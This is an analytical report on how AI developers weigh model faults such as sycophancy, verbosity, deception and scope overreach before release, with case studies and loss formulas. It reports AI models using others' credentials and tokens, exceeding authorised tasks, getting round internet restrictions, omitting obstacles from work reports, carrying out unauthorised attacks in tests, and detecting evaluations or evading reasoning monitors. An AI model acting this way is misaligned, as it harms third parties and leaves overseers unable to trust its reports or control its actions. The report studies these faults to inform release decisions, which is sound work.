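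Several Cohere employees co-wrote the study, and Cohere competes on the same leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the study's conclusions, arguing that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. It adds that two submissions of the same model scored 1069 and 1054, a difference no larger than random variation. But random variation causes the bias, because a developer that can choose which score to publish will choose 1069. The remedy is to test the highest-scoring variant again on new data. LMArena does a version of this by marking a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

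The same precaution makes sense inside a company. If OpenAI picks one of many candidates because it has the lowest sycophancy score, that score probably understates the model's sycophancy, and only a new test can show by how much.

Tests should also use the product as customers will receive it. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer said the GPT-4o update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. Tests without the system message or a user history could have missed part of the problem. Similarly, Anthropic's prompt instruction against long answers in Opus 4.7 looked safe in early tests but harmed coding quality.

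A model can also change after release without a new name. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later with a version that repeated itself less, under the same API name. Wu and colleagues therefore advise testers to record the exact model identifier, the time, the system instructions, the conversation history and the reasoning setting. Otherwise two testers could disagree without realising that they had tested different versions.

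### Comparison with the model being replaced

A release candidate can be an improvement even if it is still sycophantic or pads its answers. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 publicly available models, which on average affirmed users far more than people did. If a developer had refused to release any model with this tendency, users might have stayed with an older model that was just as sycophantic.

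The useful comparison is between the candidate and the model it will replace, using the same prompts and scoring. This can require a lot of data. Suppose the old model adds unrequested changes to 10% of its patches and the new one to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 680 tasks per model if each model were given different tasks. Running both models on the same tasks usually reduces this number.

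With only 50 tasks per model, such an increase could easily go unnoticed, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the new model was no worse.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a developer let the rate of some fault rise by one percentage point at each of five updates, the last model's rate would be five points higher than the original's, even though no single rise had looked serious. Comparing every update with the same older model would reveal the trend.

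### Checks from outside the company

A developer chooses its own tests, decides what counts as a pass and benefits if the model is released on time. Outside testers can correct for this only if they have enough information. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published the benchmarks it used to decide on releases or the technical details of its fixes for GPT-4o. OpenAI also hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify those fixes.

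Outside groups may be able to do some checking with public data. OpenAI measured how often its models behaved badly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and compared the results with rates in its own products. For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted one. If the predicted rate is one in 1,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 11,000. This is precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new version is 20% worse than the last. An outside group would also need access to the candidate before its release for the check to affect the decision.

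Wu and colleagues conclude that, in the evidence they reviewed, deployment moves faster than comparable measurement of behaviour. They listed 13 current offerings from eight developers at the start of October 2026, ten of them released or updated in September. Most of the published studies they reviewed covered earlier models, and the evidence on the newest ones came mainly from the developers' own reports and individual users' impressions. They did not search systematically, and developers may have better measurements that they haven't published, but an adopter can't rely on unpublished results.

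Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before deployment. The results would be comparable across new models if all developers faced the same tests. But developers could train for a fixed public test, as they did for the Arena leaderboard, so auditors would have to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

### How long to keep testing

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real use helps reveal subtle problems such as changes in tone. Its experience with the GPT-4o update supports this. The company says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a developer can't write realistic tests for a use it doesn't know is common.

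More testing also has diminishing returns. The first 300 trials without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%, but the next 300 lower it only to 0.5%. Meanwhile, users go without whatever the new model does better.

OpenAI could probably have found the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update without releasing it. The company already knew about sycophancy, its rules discouraged it, and testers had noticed something odd before the launch. A modest set of prompts in which users described bad decisions would probably have shown the change. Requiring that test would have delayed the update by days or weeks.

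Real use doesn't reveal a problem unless someone measures the right thing. The A/B test involved real use, and it made the update look better. The fault became obvious after the full launch, partly because it was extreme enough that users shared examples. A slightly milder version might have stayed in ChatGPT for much longer.

OpenAI's point better supports releasing in stages. If some faults appear only in use, a developer should give the model to a small group first and check for those faults before adding more people. OpenAI extended the GPT-4o update from its small test group to all users in about a day, which left little time to learn from the first users. It has since said it may add an opt-in trial phase before some launches. Volunteers are likely to be more experienced and enthusiastic than the average user, but they can at least explain what they dislike.

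Staged release works best if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. Meta can't recall a model like Llama 4 once people have downloaded it, so Meta has a stronger reason to test thoroughly before release.

### A burden of proof that rises with the harm

None of these sources specifies how much evidence is enough. The scale below is reconstructed from the cases above and the statistics of small samples. Its thresholds are illustrative, not an industry standard.

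| Effect of the tendency | Example | What the evidence should show before a general release |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice it and can easily undo it | Long chat replies | No sign that the cost outweighs the model's benefits, based on a comparison with the previous model and pilot use |
| It wastes hours or money, but users can recover | Self-verification loop | A failure rate below about 5% on typical tasks (59 trials without a failure), or a time limit that reliably contains the loss |
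| Users may not notice it, or it harms others | Sycophancy | No worsening of people's judgement compared with the previous model, based on a dedicated test, a user experiment and an outside check |
| Nobody can undo it | Deleting the only copy of credentials | A rate below a limit set in advance, such as 0.1% (about 3,000 trials without a failure), confirmed by outside testers and a staged release |

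In the first row, anyone who wants to delay the release has to show that the fault is serious. From the second row down, the developer has to show that the fault is rare or limited enough. The weight given to an expert tester's unexplained doubt should therefore depend on the row. If the testers think that a model's replies are a little long, the developer can reasonably release it and keep measuring. If they think that the model is manipulating people but can't say how, the developer should investigate before releasing it.

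The scale's obvious weakness is that the developer has to judge severity before it has all the evidence. OpenAI's testers were partly thinking about tone and style, which would have put the GPT-4o update in the first row when it belonged in the third. When severity is unclear, it's safer to start with the stricter standard and relax it as evidence comes in.

Some of the required tests would also be impractical. A developer can run 3,000 short file-cleaning tasks on copies of real folders, but 3,000 runs of 24 hours would take more than eight years one after another and would be very expensive in parallel. If the developer can't gather enough evidence that a model rarely causes irreversible damage, it can withhold the permissions that make the damage possible. It then only has to check that the restriction works.

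## Which tendencies stop a release

Restricting an agent's permissions can stop it from deleting files, but not from telling its user that it finished a job when it didn't. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. We know of no developer that has held back a model only because it wrote too much.

### What separates a nuisance from a launch-blocking fault

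Five factors seem to explain most of the decisions below: whether users can notice the tendency in time, whether they can undo its effects, whether they can switch it off, how much harm one occurrence does, and how often it occurs. We know of no published list of these factors.

The factors interact, and a simple formula, which is our own reconstruction, shows how:

expected loss per task = (1 − s) × f × [d × r + (1 − d) × h]

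Here f is how often the tendency appears when nobody tries to suppress it, and s is the share of use in which a prompt or setting switches it off. The chance that someone notices the problem in time is d. If they do, the burden of fixing it is r, and if they don't, the harm is h. When nobody can undo the damage, noticing it doesn't help, so r is as large as h.

The numbers in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how a rare fault can outweigh a common one.

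| | Padded reply | False report that work is finished | Deleting the only copy of a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (f) | 40% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Switched off (s) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Noticed in time (d) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost if noticed (r) | 0.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Cost if not noticed (h) | Not needed | 600 minutes | 6,000 minutes |
| Loss per 1,000 tasks | 100 minutes | 3,150 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

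Padding is 40 times as common as false reports in this example, but takes up about a thirtieth as much of users' time. If users or automated checks caught 90% of false reports instead of 50%, the time lost to them would fall from 3,150 minutes to 870. The same improvement in monitoring would not reduce the loss from deleted files.

An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. Padding wastes half a minute in each of hundreds of replies, while one user loses 100 hours of work with the deleted file. A developer could reasonably refuse to release a model that deletes users' work, even if its total benefits exceeded the losses.

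A tendency can also be more serious in some settings than in others, as Opus 5's long replies to people in crisis showed. A developer can therefore release a wordy model for general use but keep it out of a particular service until it has fixed the problem.

### Why deception is worse than excess length

Overelaboration usually doesn't stop a release because it does badly on only one of the five factors, frequency. Deception is more serious because it makes other faults harder to notice. If an agent fixing a bug adds 600 unrequested lines and lists them in its summary, the programmer can delete them. But if the summary mentions only the bug fix, the programmer may approve the whole patch without noticing the extra code.

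Deception is also hard to switch off with an instruction, because the user can't easily tell whether the instruction worked. To know whether a report is honest, the user has to check the work it describes, which is what they wanted to avoid by asking for a report. By contrast, a user who asks for brevity can see at once whether the model complied.

A model's tendency to act beyond its authorisation can count against release on several factors at once. The action may affect people who never chose to use the model, and they may be unable to undo it or even learn that it happened.

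Overelaboration can turn into unauthorised action by small steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a weekly sales report that has stopped updating. The agent fixes it and adds a chart nobody wanted, which is a nuisance. It then changes a settings file that three other reports depend on, which affects colleagues who didn't ask for anything. Finally, when a server rejects its login, the agent finds a colleague's password in an old script and uses it. This last step might take only one line of code, but it is the most serious of the three because the user had no right to give the agent that access and hadn't tried to.

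Scope expansion is more than a problem of style when an agent regularly changes things outside the task, uses access that nobody gave it, or leaves the additions out of its report. These behaviours are a better guide to whether to stop a release than the amount of extra work the agent does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

Until 2025, OpenAI had no firm rule for stopping a release over ordinary behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was also extending its tests for hallucination (confidently making false claims) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

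After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it. It also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when results such as A/B tests looked good. It said it would include known limitations when announcing smaller updates, as it already did for major models.

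The promise is broad, but it sets no limit on how much deception or unreliability is acceptable, so OpenAI can consider a problem, decide it is tolerable, and still keep the promise. The list doesn't name overelaboration. A self-verification loop that delivers nothing would probably count as a reliability problem, and constant padding might count as a personality problem, but these are our interpretations.

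Anthropic's best-known commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the ability to help create biological weapons. It doesn't cover habits like padding and unrequested refactoring. In the assessment of Opus 5, overelaboration even counted as a reason to think the model less dangerous. Anthropic can still delay a model over an ordinary habit, but the policy doesn't require it to.

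Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 even though the model's system card reported an increase in overly agentic behaviour, meaning that the model took risky actions without first asking the user. In one case the model needed to log in to GitHub, found an access token that it had identified as somebody else's, and used it. Anthropic concluded that the increase did not affect its deployment assessment.

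Using another person's token is quite similar to the password example above, so Opus 4.6's behaviour had arguably gone beyond a nuisance and become unauthorised action. Anthropic may have judged such cases too rare or too minor to outweigh the model's benefits. Its decision at least shows that a developer can find and report this kind of behaviour without treating it as a reason to stop a release.

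Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview two months later because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. It gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. A model equally good at finding and exploiting security flaws would have raised the same concern even if it were concise and never exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra by capability when it released the model in September 2026. It initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers and planned to make the rest of the model widely available.

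### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete.

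On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. In some cases it turned to external tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

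Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI wants an agent that keeps going when a task gets hard but stays within its permitted scope. Both depend on how the agent responds to obstacles, so training it to give up less often may lead it to finish more jobs but also ignore more limits.

A more persistent agent can be worse, as this invented example shows. Suppose an older model gives up on 100 out of 1,000 tasks. It could have finished 80 of them by permitted means, but needed to ask first on the other 20. A newer model finishes 75 of the 80, saving its users an hour each time, or 75 hours in total. It also goes ahead without permission on 15 of the 20. If those 15 unauthorised actions lose users more than five hours each on average, the newer model does more harm than good. A benchmark that counted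 only finished tasks would still show an improvement of 90 tasks.

None of these reports gives the rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether deception or scope mattered more to the decision.

Shortly before it reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI stopped some of its training after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The company said the two cases were separate. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the deception, reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

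The decision applied to one model, not the whole 6.1 series. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. By then the company had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

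The new model still had some trouble reporting its work honestly. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and a second new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that prevents the model from completing a task.

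Suppose an agent can't reach a company's customer database, so it tests a program on made-up records. If it reports that all the tests passed but doesn't mention that it couldn't reach the database, the user will be misled about whether the program works, even if every statement in the report is true.

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline doesn't name the model it was compared with. The size of the increase is also unclear, because doubling could mean a rise from 0.5% to 1% or from 20% to 40%, and the second would matter much more to a programmer.

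Over the same period, OpenAI reduced overelaboration. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of professional work, while using 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI also described the newer model's writing as having less filler. A developer that measured only length and quality would have seen both improve and missed the change in what the model left out of its reports. We know of no evidence that training for shorter output caused the omissions, though this would be worth testing.

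### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

There is good evidence that OpenAI now treats deception and scope violations as possible reasons to stop a model. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation process, which a model must go through before OpenAI's own staff can use it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, coding deception and hallucination, and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model.

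But that decision didn't test the hardest part of the promise, to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the measurements looked good. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had found the problems, so the company didn't have to choose between good scores and a few uneasy experts, as it had with GPT-4o. We also know of no launch that OpenAI has said it stopped over personality or hallucination.

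Concerns that can stop a release don't always do so. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra knowing that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one kind of honesty. That may have been reasonable if the difference was small. The model also did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed the worst problems in 6.1. But OpenAI hasn't published a limit, so nobody outside the company can tell what it was or whether it changed between September and November.

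The evidence on whether models stay within scope is harder to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

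The two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs rely on) in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs the model continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds, and sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it.

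Part of the difference between the models may come from skill. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of those it starts. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often things would go wrong in ordinary use. But the results do show that OpenAI's score of 0% applied to one kind of test and couldn't establish that GPT-6 Astra generally stays within scope.

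The AISI results concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released, but some coverage mentions them as if they explained why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Six decisions compared

| Model | Relevant finding | Decision | How the developer explained or handled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More risky actions without asking the user | Released, February 2026 | The increase did not affect Anthropic's deployment assessment |
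| Claude Mythos Preview | Dangerous cybersecurity capabilities | Withheld from general release, April 2026 | Selected organisations received access |
| Claude Opus 5 | Long replies, scope expansion and self-verification loops | Released, July 2026 | Anthropic documented the habits and advised users on prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cybersecurity capabilities | Released with restrictions, September 2026 | Testers received the most advanced functions first |
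| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and poor adherence to scope | Shelved, September 2026 | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety and alignment bar |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More omission of known obstacles | Released, November 2026 | OpenAI reported the finding and expanded its monitoring |

In these cases, developers restricted access to models with dangerous capabilities and gave users advice about overelaboration. Deception and acting beyond scope stopped some releases but not others. Opus 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra both acted without permission, but only Opus 4.6 was released to the public. The two companies may have different standards, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse. They haven't published results from a common test that would show which explanation is right.

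### What two outside standards would ask

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. An organisation that follows it has to determine whether an AI system achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. It also has to document the risks it hasn't removed to the organisations that acquire the system and the people who use it. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

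A developer deciding whether to release a verbose model would first consider what the model is for. Long replies matter little in a tool that drafts reports for an editor to cut, but they could defeat the purpose of a tool that answers drivers' questions aloud. If the developer released the model, it would tell adopters about the remaining problems, such as extra review time and the risk that readers trust a long explanation too much.

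The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more specific procedure for software in medical devices. A maker applying to sell a device lists the software's known unresolved anomalies, describes how each one affects safety and effectiveness, and explains why it left the anomaly unfixed.

Suppose a company sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital nurses, and the summaries were often three times as long as necessary. In an entry in the style of the FDA's list, the company might write that the extra text delays the nurse and could hide a warning about an allergy. It might justify leaving the fault in place by pointing out that the software always shows allergies in a separate box at the top, but it would need evidence that nurses see the box. If the warnings appeared only in the seventh paragraph, the company could not justify the fault by saying that users can skip the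 extra text.

The FDA's approach is hard to apply directly to a general-purpose model. A device has a stated use, so its maker can work out what a fault would do in that use. OpenAI doesn't know whether someone will use GPT-6.2 Astra to check a contract or to plan a birthday party. NIST's framework fits better because it calls for telling adopters about the remaining risks, and adopters know how they will use the model.

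But system cards would be better if, like the FDA's list, they had to give a reason for each entry. A developer can describe a tendency in detail without saying why it released the model with it. The reason would be easy to give for verbosity, since most users can shorten the replies with a prompt, but harder to give for omitted obstacles, because the user doesn't know what is missing.

Neither standard would stop a release merely because the model was verbose. Both would require the developer to consider particular users and record its conclusion. Doing so could reveal the few uses where long answers are dangerous.

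### Who judges the developer's decision

An obvious objection is that the developer decides what counts as serious while it stands to profit from the release. According to Bloomberg, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and Anthropic was days from listing its shares. OpenAI advertised better results than Anthropic's strongest Fable model at a fraction of the cost. A company in that position has a strong incentive to conclude that a fault is just below the level that would block a launch, especially if it hasn't stated that level in advance.

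The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that commercial pressure doesn't always lead to a release. OpenAI gave up the October launch just before its annual developer conference, a convenient place to present a new model. But it was also under unusual scrutiny. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, as Digital Trends notes, and Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Caution may also have been good for business, since companies are unlikely to delegate work to an agent that misreports it. We can't tell from this one case how OpenAI would act without such scrutiny.

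Disclosure limits the problem by letting others judge the decision and more easily hold the company to account. OpenAI published the finding about omitted obstacles on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Owen advised programmers the same day to run the tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them. Mowshowitz criticises much of what the system card describes, but he credits OpenAI with plainly reporting that the new models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules) before it adjusted them.

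Disclosure mainly helps people who read system cards, though, and it doesn't protect third parties. If an agent uses someone's password without permission, that person gains nothing from a warning to the agent's user.

Outside testing can show when a developer's own results are too reassuring. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, AISI found far more unauthorised behaviour than OpenAI's score of 0% suggested. But AISI had no veto, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. An outside tester can inform that decision and perhaps embarrass a company that ignores its findings.

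Outside tests may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the results can mislead an independent tester as badly as they mislead the developer.

A developer could make its judgement easier to check by setting a limit before it sees the results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could have stated in advance how large an increase in omitted obstacles would stop the launch. Readers of the system card could then have compared the measured increase with the limit, and an outside tester could have repeated the measurement.

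## Correcting the tendency before or after release

A developer that decides a tendency isn't serious enough to stop a release still has to choose how to correct it, and whether to do so before or after the launch. The timing depends partly on the method, because rewriting a system prompt can take an afternoon, while retraining a model may take months.

### Five ways to correct a tendency

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, not published figures.

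| Method | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Other behaviour changes too, and users have to adapt |
| System prompt | Hours to write, weeks to test | Everyone who uses that product, but not adopters who build on the model directly | Quality can fall on tasks that nobody tested |
| Effort setting | Immediate | Nearly everyone if the developer changes the default, few people if users have to change it | The model also thinks less about hard problems |
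| Product design | Days or weeks | Everyone who uses that product | It can hide the extra text without saving any tokens |
| User's own instructions | Immediate | Only the people who write them | They can cut useful work or conflict with other instructions |

A setting that users must change themselves will probably not correct a model's habit for most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code appeared to have frozen, so on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and a menu for choosing the effort level, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

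Product design can help readers without changing the model, for example by collapsing its running commentary. But customers still pay for the hidden tokens, and the hidden text may include the only mention of a change they didn't request. Design can do more about scope expansion. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent carries them out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Such a classifier can work even when the model ignores its instructions, but only against actions it recognises as a problem.

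### The word limit in Opus 4.7

Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's verbosity made the model smarter on hard problems, but still tried to reduce the verbosity before launch through training, prompting and changes to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking. One line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls (steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words, and limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

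Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with the model on 16 April. The company was also investigating complaints about Claude Code at the time, and as part of that work it ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one contributed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

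The evidence against the line is weaker than the quick reversal suggests. Anthropic hasn't said which evaluation showed the drop, how many others it ran or what the margin of error was. If a company runs enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. A drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting one line also has little downside, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to act. The company says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have been harmless alone.

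The drop also doesn't prove that long output makes the model smarter. The limit may have removed plans or notes the model needed later in the task. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suggested that instructions to be brief made the model skip both rereading its sources and writing the commentary that would have exposed a mismatch. The user also claimed that verbosity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five faults at once, and the evidence is one person's account.

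Anthropic was running the wrong tests, so several more weeks of them would not have revealed the problem. Even with the right tests, a developer would need to run about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 67%.

Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It would restrict model-specific changes to the model they were meant for, since the word limit had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Any change that might make the model less capable would get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More of the company's staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of a test version.

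### Experiments in which brevity helped

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that a word limit could make large models much more accurate. Hakim first gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models beat large ones, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because they elaborated too much.

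To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones under three conditions. In one, the models could write as much as they liked. In another, they had to stay under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. In the last, they had to give only the answer.

The word limit cut the large models' median output from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. When Hakim allowed the models to write only the answer, the gap between the groups narrowed further, to 7.8 points, but accuracy declined in both groups, so some written reasoning was evidently useful.

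The effect of the word limit varied between benchmarks. In this table, a positive number means the small models did better, and a negative number means the large models did better.

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Gap without a limit | Gap with the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
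| MMLU-STEM (scientific knowledge) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

The two reversals in the study's title therefore come from only 24 problems. Hakim attributes the BoolQ result to the fact that those questions require a model to combine information from several sentences, so cutting the explanation removes useful reasoning.

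The improvement is probably smaller than reported. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, so almost any change to the prompt might have improved their results, just as retesting the students with the worst marks usually raises their average. The study didn't include an equally forceful instruction about something other than length, which would have helped to separate the effect of asking for brevity from the effect of changing the prompt at all. Hakim also acknowledges that he chose the large models partly because they overelaborated more, which makes the result an upper bound. Two of the four large models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the 70 billion he uses elsewhere to define a large model.

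### How both results can hold

Hakim tested the word limit only on the 7.7% of problems where large models had fallen behind, whereas Anthropic saw a drop on a whole evaluation. A gain of 26.3 points on those problems adds about 2 points to the overall score. A loss of just over 2 points on the other 92.3% would cancel that gain, and a larger loss would lower the overall score even if the limit corrected many of the selected answers.

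The tasks were also very different. A school mathematics problem has one short answer, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A coding agent may open 30 files and run tests, and what it writes between those steps can help it keep track of the work. The BoolQ result suggests that even a single question can need some elaboration if the model has to combine several pieces of information.

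Changing the model instead of the prompt had a similar effect on MiMo-V2-Flash, an earlier Xiaomi model. Xiaomi (2026) compared the original with an update labelled 0204. On AIME25, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the update used 30% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, output was 15% shorter and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, output was 14% shorter and accuracy hardly changed.

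The shorter output may not have caused the loss on AIME25, because the update could have changed other things. The loss is also only about one problem, since AIME25 has 30. But the results are consistent with Anthropic's view that longer output can help on hard problems, and they show that a developer can sometimes cut a model's output by 15% without an obvious drawback.

A developer should be wary of applying one word limit to every task. It could instead ask the model for short answers to simple questions, set no limit for difficult work, and test the change on a sample of all the tasks people use the model for.

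### When releasing first is better

Releasing a model before correcting it makes sense if the model is worth using in the meantime, its harms are reversible, the developer can replace it with a corrected version, and the release doesn't delay the correction by much. We inferred these conditions from the cases in this report and know of no developer that has published such a list.

The net-gain formula gives the value of a model for one task. Extending it over time gives the advantage of releasing first:

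advantage = t × v − d × (c − v) − S − H

Here t is the number of days the developer would spend correcting the model if it delayed release. Each day, the flawed model is worth v more than the model people already use, and the corrected one is worth c more. If releasing early slows the correction, d is the number of days lost. S is the extra time users spend adapting because they change models twice, and H is the expected harm that a later correction can't undo.

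Suppose a team would save 20 minutes a day with the flawed model and 40 with the corrected one. The correction takes 60 days. Releasing the flawed model first means the team switches models twice, and the extra switch takes 300 minutes. If the release doesn't delay the correction and does no lasting harm, releasing first saves the team 900 minutes more than waiting (60 × 20 − 300). If it delays the correction by 15 days, the advantage falls to 600 minutes, and at 45 days it disappears.

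With the same numbers and no delay, the developer should wait if the correction would take less than 15 days, because the team would barely recover the time it spent adapting. OpenAI could probably have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy within days or weeks, so it had little to gain by launching first.

The flawed model can also be worse than the old one for some users, which makes v negative. A developer can limit that loss by keeping the old model available, but this helps only users who notice they were better off with it. H is the hardest term to estimate. Minutes are a reasonable unit for long answers and oversized patches, but not for a crisis conversation that went badly.

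Early release can delay a correction if the staff who would retrain the model are busy supporting customers. Once a model is selling well, a developer also has less reason to spend money fixing a tendency that customers tolerate. But early release can also speed up a correction, because users find faults that staff missed.

### Sixty days from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If the company had waited until Opus 5.5 was ready, users might have lost about two months of access to Opus 5.

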